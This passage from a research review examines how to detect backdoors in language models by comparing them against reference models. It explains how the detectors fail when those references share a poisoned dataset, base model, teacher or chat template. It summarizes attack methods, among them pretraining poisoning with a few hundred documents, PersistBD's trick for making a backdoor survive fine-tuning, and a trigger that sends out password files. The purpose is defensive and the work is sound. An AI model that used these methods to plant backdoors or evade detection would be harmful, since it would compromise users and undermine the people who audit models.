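$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

The raw scores are nearly useless, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning of the same base. Between two unrelated clean models, Khilar found a correlation of 0.78. The program therefore compares pairs of clean models in the same way, and calculates how far the suspect's score for each token is from the clean average:

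$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \text{clean average for } k}{\text{clean standard deviation for } k}$$

As an invented example, suppose "capital" scores 9 in the suspect model, and its clean average is 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its $z$ is then 1. Suppose "ledger" scores only 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $z$ is 10, so it goes to the top of the list.

The method needs at least five clean models, plus one more to subtract from the suspect model. Khilar tested it on 14 backdoored models built from two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top candidate token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

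Other weight-based methods have needed more examples. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses 400 clean adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) to calibrate its detector. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfectly separating clean from backdoored adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using simple measures of the size of the weight changes. But Khilar cites a detector of this kind whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 (0.5 is no better than guessing) at 7 billion. Khilar's own main tests used models of at most half a billion parameters and a single artificial task.

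### False alarms from a different learning rate

The auditor can also use the same calculation for the simpler task of deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor flags the model if its highest $z$ for any token exceeds the highest value from clean models set aside for this purpose. This test flagged every backdoored model in Khilar's experiments, but also two of six clean ones.

Those two clean models had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had changed less than those of the reference models. Subtracting a reference model therefore probably left mostly the reference's own changes, which would not have been expected from the clean comparisons. The scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold, but an auditor would still have accused two innocent suppliers.

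Khilar's correction rescales each model's weight changes to the typical size among the clean models before subtracting. With this correction, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Rescaling handles differences in size, but a supplier may also have used different data or a different training method. A mystery shopper can avoid much of this problem by specifying both, but someone who downloads a finished model may not even know what was used.

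An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the search for the trigger. During the poisoned training, Khilar penalized any weight change that acted strongly on the trigger. With two triggers and four penalty strengths, the backdoor still worked every time, but the method never returned part of the trigger as its top candidate. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the program examined, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. An auditor could look at the top candidate from each place instead, though Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

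### How readily a model learns a new backdoor

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) try to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. They start from the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The auditor invents a new trigger and a malicious answer, then starts to teach this backdoor to both the suspect model and a clean baseline. The auditor flags the suspect if its initial loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the malicious answer, is lower than the baseline's by more than a set threshold.

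In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a version with nine backdoors started training with a clearly lower loss than the clean version, but the two losses became similar within about 20 steps. The difference was about the same when the suspect model had fewer backdoors, even just one.

This is much weaker evidence than the mystery-shopping study provides. Rachapudi and colleagues don't report how often the test would flag clean models, and one baseline can't show how much clean models vary. A clean model fine-tuned on similar-looking answers might also have a low initial loss. The old backdoors and the new one also came from two halves of the same dataset, so the suspect's initial loss may have been low because the new backdoor resembled the old ones. A set of clean models with different training histories would help settle this.

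BackFlush can also remove backdoors by training the model on harmless extra data and then making it unlearn that data. This reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 1% on three larger models. Removal doesn't need a clean model, so someone who doubts the detection step could skip it and apply removal to every model.

### When the clean set is not clean

All of these methods could go wrong if the reference models also have backdoors. How badly they go wrong depends on how many reference models have backdoors and whether they have the same one.

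Suppose an auditor has five reference models and flags any suspect model whose median distance from them is above 0.3. Any two clean models are 0.1 apart, and so are any two models with the same backdoor. Every other pair is 0.5 apart.

| Reference models with the backdoor | Clean suspect's distances | Median | Distances of a suspect with the same backdoor | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
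| Two | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 |

Two backdoored reference models don't change either median. With three, the backdoored behavior becomes the baseline, so the auditor passes the backdoored suspect and flags the clean one. By the same reasoning, a set of 14 models can tolerate six with the same backdoor.

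Backdoors in the reference models do less harm if they differ from each other. If three of the five reference models each have a different backdoor, the auditor still wrongly flags a clean suspect, because three of its distances are 0.5. But the auditor also catches a backdoored suspect, because its median distance is 0.5 even if it shares a backdoor with one of the three.

The auditor can check the reference models for backdoors by measuring the distances between them before testing any suspect model. If three of five have the same backdoor and two are clean, the models will fall into two groups. This shows that something is wrong, but not which group is clean. If all five have the same backdoor, they will form a single group and the auditor will get no warning.

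The last case may be the most realistic, because an auditor who trains every reference model on the same data is more likely to end up with a backdoor in all of them than in only two. In the mystery-shopping scenario, the provider also trains on the authority's dataset, so if that dataset is poisoned, the ordered model will have the same backdoor as the 14 "clean" models and pass.

A poisoned base model would cause a similar problem for methods that examine weight changes, because a backdoor already in the base wouldn't show up as a change. In *Malice in Agentland*, a detector of this kind missed backdoors that AI agents had inherited from their base model. BackFlush looks even more fragile. It measures how easily a model learns any backdoor, so a baseline with a completely different backdoor could hide the suspect model's.

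### Experiments with contaminated references

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants backdoors in a set of reference models that a detector treats as clean. Some related experiments give an idea of what would happen.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that relies on trusted images rather than trusted models. One version of the detector had a 98.4% chance of ranking a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one. This fell to 93.1% when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, but only to 98.3% when 5% contained a different trigger. As in the example with five models, contamination hurt detection much more when the trigger was shared.

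RTTD, the method that sends one training job to several cloud providers, comes closer because it compares whole models and doesn't assume that any particular one is clean. In the main experiments of *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, eight of 16 servers planted backdoors, each a different one. Over 15 runs, RTTD judged 239 of the 240 servers correctly. It looks for the tightest cluster among the distances between all pairs of models. Models from honest servers are close to one another, while models with different backdoors are scattered. A median distance would have failed because each honest server had seven honest counterparts and eight malicious ones. About six honest servers were enough for 95% accuracy, even when they made up 27% of the total, but the customer has to assume in advance how many are honest.

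That advantage depends on the backdoors being different. When RTTD detected a provider that had returned five identical backdoored models, the other ten models were clean. The researchers expect many wrong verdicts when models with the same backdoor equal or outnumber the clean ones, but they didn't test this.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, did run a version of it in federated learning, where several participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the changes. Some defences protect the combined model by discarding changes that look unusual. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which presents one such defence, states the usual assumption that fewer than half the participants are malicious. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, no participants were malicious, but some had unknowingly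 trained on data with the same backdoor. Two defences, Krum and FreqFed, kept the attack success rate close to zero while fewer than half the participants had the poisoned data. Both failed once most participants had it, because the backdoor was no longer unusual.

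## How independent two real models are

The earlier example used a made-up 1% chance that a common cause would plant matching backdoors in two models. The real chance is unknown because nobody can count the backdoors in published models. However, researchers have tested most of the ways one source could put the same backdoor into two models, and measured how often models in use make the same mistakes.

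### Poisoned text on the web

Companies train large language models on text from the public web, so two companies that have never worked together may use many of the same pages. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in such datasets. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public dataset.

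Souly and colleagues, whose 250-document study Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison by percentage, which made larger datasets look safer. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

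With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

Two developers' models could end up with matching backdoors even if their datasets share no poisoned pages. For example, if an attacker publishes 1,000 pages with the same trigger and target, and each developer's filters let through a different 300, both models could learn the backdoor.

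Gibberish is a simple target, though, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the model from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test post-training. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All the later training data were clean. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the target was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent issued this command at least once in 32 attempts:

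| Model size | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The most effective poison stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Poison that imitated conversations with an agent succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts to the largest model. The attacker doesn't have to know a developer's architecture or conversation format, so the same pages could work against several companies' models.

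This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. With the full set of poisoned documents, the rare string had worked on 10.5%.

A small reference model could expose a larger model's backdoor even if both had trained on the same poison. On at least 79% of the prompts with the file-path trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once and the smallest never did. But a much weaker model also disagrees with the larger one more often on ordinary inputs, which was a problem for CleanGen.

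### One poisoned dataset, several companies' models

The closest test of matching backdoors across suppliers is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). It used a dataset of questions and short answers to plant a backdoor whose trigger was a mention of Ronald Reagan and whose target was a preference for Catholicism. Google's Gemma 3 rewrote the questions under an instruction to favour Reagan, then wrote the answers under an instruction to favour Catholicism. Filters removed every example that mentioned either subject or openly praised it. The final dataset contained 25,000 of the remaining examples and 25,000 clean ones.

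Draganov and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on the dataset: Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and OLMo 2 from the research institute Ai2. All four named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. They had matching backdoors despite differences in architecture, starting model and supplier. Two defences tried on this dataset failed to stop the attack. In one, a language model that had been told about the attack removed suspicious examples, and in the other, a language model reworded every answer.

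Half of this dataset was poisoned. In related tests, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in the experiments with 250 documents. The method therefore threatens people who download a ready-made fine-tuning dataset more than those who collect text from the web.

Models also varied in how strongly they learned the preference. A version without a trigger made Qwen3-14B name Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74% and Gemma 4 12B in 6%. If backdoors vary as much, two models with the same backdoor could often disagree.

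### Shared base models

Developers often build on another company's model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built from Kimi K2.5. If a base model has a backdoor, all models built on it may inherit the backdoor.

To test how well a backdoor survives, Zhan and colleagues planted one in three coding models. When the code contained the comment "# |TEST MODE|", the model sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of software tasks and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They also tested a version of the attack, called PersistBD, that prepares the backdoor to survive this training. The table gives attack success rates:

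| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had worked every time before this training. Fine-tuning removed most of their effect, but reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left.

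PersistBD builds on a simple approximation. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's target. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the developer's loss on clean data. After one training step of size $\eta$ on clean data, the backdoor's loss is about

$$L_b - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

The attacker can start with a lower $L_b$, which means a stronger backdoor. They can also adjust the model so that $g_b$ and $g_c$ conflict less, so clean training damages the backdoor less. This adjustment requires examples of the same kind of task, but not the developer's own data.

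Other experiments give very different survival rates. In *Malice in Agentland*, backdoored agents still had attack success rates above 90% on one benchmark and 100% on another after training on thousands of clean examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by input length. Its success rate fell to about 40% after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that had almost never activated before.

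Comparing two models built on the same base helps a defender more when the backdoor only partly survives in each. Suppose the backdoor works 20% of the time in each model, independently. When one model sends the passwords, the other does the same only 20% of the time, so the comparison catches 80% of successful attacks. At PersistBD's 76% success rate, it catches only 24%. The true catch rates are probably lower, because a backdoor that both models inherited is likely to work on the same inputs in each.

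The defender could also try to remove the backdoor from one of the models. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor, with a known trigger, on top of an unknown one. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, this alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived, weakened, or switched to the new backdoor's target. Huang and colleagues then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, which removed almost all of the remaining original backdoors. If a defender treats only one of the two models, an attack on the untreated model should make them disagree, even if the treated model still responds to the original trigger but with a new target.

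### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The student can learn from the text the teacher generates or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher has a backdoor, each of its students may learn it.

Most existing backdoors don't survive distillation on clean data. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used six backdoored versions of Llama 2 as teachers and trained students to match their output probabilities. The attacks succeeded 10% to 93% of the time on the teachers but less than 6% of the time on the students. The triggers were mostly rare strings that hardly ever appeared in the training prompts, so distillation didn't train the students to copy the teachers' responses to them.

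De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several common words that seldom appear together. Each word alone slightly raises the probability the teacher assigns to the malicious output. The effect is too small to show in the teacher's answers, but the student learns it from the probabilities over many examples. With these triggers, attacks on students succeeded up to about 60% of the time. Some attacks still worked when the student's training prompts came from a different dataset than the attacker expected.

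Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of distillation using a similar trigger, made up of the words "name", "difference" and "many". The target was a refusal to answer. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was present:

| Teacher | Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
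|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

A student that learns only from text therefore seems fairly safe, as long as the trigger doesn't appear in its training prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put the trigger "tq" at the end of 150 of 3,000 training prompts, and the backdoored teacher refused those 150. A small Qwen student that learned from the teacher's text then refused 62% of triggered prompts, and one that also learned from the teacher's probabilities refused 95%.

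They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the refusal for the triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. Two such models could therefore have matching backdoors because they shared poisoned examples, even without a common teacher.

A student's backdoor may also respond to different inputs from its teacher's. The Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts that ended in a pair of letters other than the trigger "tq", such as "zx", but their students refused only 44%. Someone who didn't know the trigger could add random pairs of letters to prompts and see a teacher and its student disagree more than half the time. On prompts with "tq", the two models would nearly always agree. Offline inspection could therefore work better than a run-time check for these models.

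### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the cat.

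Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student had the same starting model, and offered a theoretical explanation. In a simplified version, suppose the student starts with weights $\theta$, and training has changed the teacher's weights to $\theta + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ contains the love of cats. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\delta$. One training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this change points the same way as $\delta$, we multiply the two:

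$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J\delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different $J$, and this guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments have given conflicting results on whether teacher and student must have the same starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that a shared starting model isn't necessary, although transfer through lists of numbers was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference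 than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and a preference for bears then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

The effect also seems fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues still found it in that case. It also usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training.

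Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, and the evidence on backdoors is mixed. When Mansurov and colleagues trained students on number lists from backdoored teachers, the students refused at most 2% of triggered prompts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions other work in which backdoors did transfer. For now, poisoned datasets and shared base models seem more dangerous than this kind of transfer.

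### How often models make the same mistakes

A defender who can't find out how two models were made can still measure how similarly they behave. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models of a pair answered wrongly, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

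| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher when the models came from the same company and 8 points higher when they had the same base architecture. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed about 5 points more often than two average ones, and on HELM the difference was about 13 points. Choosing a model from another company with another architecture therefore reduces the rate of shared mistakes, but it stays far above chance.

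Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and again found strongly correlated errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues developed a measure of error similarity that also accounts for the models' accuracy and the probabilities they give to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's team also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

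Newer studies also suggest that having different developers is a poor guide to whether two models are independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

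*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a better guide to independence, using only the models' outputs. It estimates the length of the shortest program that would turn one model's answer into the other's. Among 38 models, pairs that needed a longer program gave the same wrong answer less often in all ten groups of benchmarks, although the relationship was modest (an average partial association of −0.22).

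These measurements are only indirect evidence about backdoors. Models can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard or misleading, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. A shared backdoor also barely affects the measurements. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on standard benchmarks, so two otherwise unrelated models that had learned the same backdoor would still look unrelated.

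Extreme similarity is more informative because it may well mean that two models have a common origin. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A defender should avoid pairing models this similar.

If the weights are public, the defender can test directly for a shared starting model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that correctly identified every related pair among 21 models. However, these tests check only whether the models started from separate random weights, so two models that did so and then trained on the same poisoned dataset would count as independent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also tests whether one model was trained independently of another,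 but its methods require one developer's training data, which companies may not want to disclose.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Clean models can share weaknesses that work much like matching backdoors. Suppose one man in a public face dataset wears the same unusual hat in nearly all his photographs. Two models trained on that dataset might both learn to recognise him partly by the hat, and a stranger wearing it could then pass as him. Comparing the models would not reveal this weakness, because both would make the same mistake.

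Different language models have similar weaknesses. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed strings of characters on openly available models and found that the same strings made chatbots from several companies answer harmful requests. Inputs that get past a model's safety training are called jailbreaks. Mansurov and colleagues cite work by Angell and colleagues (2025) in which jailbreaks transferred better between models with more similar internal representations, and distilling one model from another on harmless data increased the transfer.

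Shared associations may also explain how one poisoned dataset could affect several companies' models. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between styles of wording and subjects during pretraining. An attacker can then use those associations without access to the base models.

### Tampered files in model repositories

Reports of malicious models in public repositories often concern malicious code in the files rather than backdoors in the weights. Loading a model stored in some file formats can run a program on the user's computer. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Some may have been researchers' experiments.

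Comparing models does not protect against such code, because the code runs before either model gives an output. If both models run on the same computer, the code could alter the other model or the program that compares them. The defender should use file formats that store only numbers and run the two models on separate machines.

PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security, is a public example of altered weights. The company edited an open language model to give a false answer about who first walked on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's. Comparing the edited model with the original would have exposed the change as soon as someone asked both models that question. The DeepSeek R1 case that Banerjee and Aarne describe came from poisoned training text rather than edited weights.

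We can't tell from these reports how common backdoors in weights are. Scanners can search a file for suspicious commands but can't reliably recognise a backdoor among billions of numbers, so malicious code is much more likely than a backdoor in the weights to be publicly reported.

A model download can also contain a chat template, which formats the user's messages before the model reads them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide a backdoor in the template without any training or access to the training data. Third parties often compress and republish well-known models, so someone who republished two unrelated models could give both the same malicious template. The defender can avoid this by taking templates from the original developers.

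### Which differences block which routes

The table shows whether each difference between two models would prevent them from sharing a backdoor or weakness if they were otherwise as alike as possible. "Supplier" means the organisation that delivers the finished model, and "partly" means that the difference makes a match weaker or less likely. The answers for contractors, templates and separate attacks come from reasoning about how those attacks work, because no experiment described here tested them on pairs of models.

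An attacker who knows which two models a defender will use can also attack each one separately, for example by poisoning two different datasets with the same trigger and target. None of the four differences prevents this, although keeping the choice of models secret makes it harder. Choosing a model that differs in every respect may also make the comparison less sensitive, as happened with FaceNet and InsightFace.

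| Route | Different dataset | Different architecture | Different starting model | Different supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Only if it excludes the attacker's pages | No | No | No |
| Poisoned fine-tuning dataset | Yes | No | No | No |
| Backdoored base model | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher's probabilities | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Subliminal learning | Yes, if it contains no outputs from the same teacher | Partly | Partly | No |
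| Same contractor or insider | No | No | No | Yes, if the contractor or insider worked for only one |
| Malicious chat template | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weakness that nobody planted | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Separate attacks on both models | No | No | No | No |
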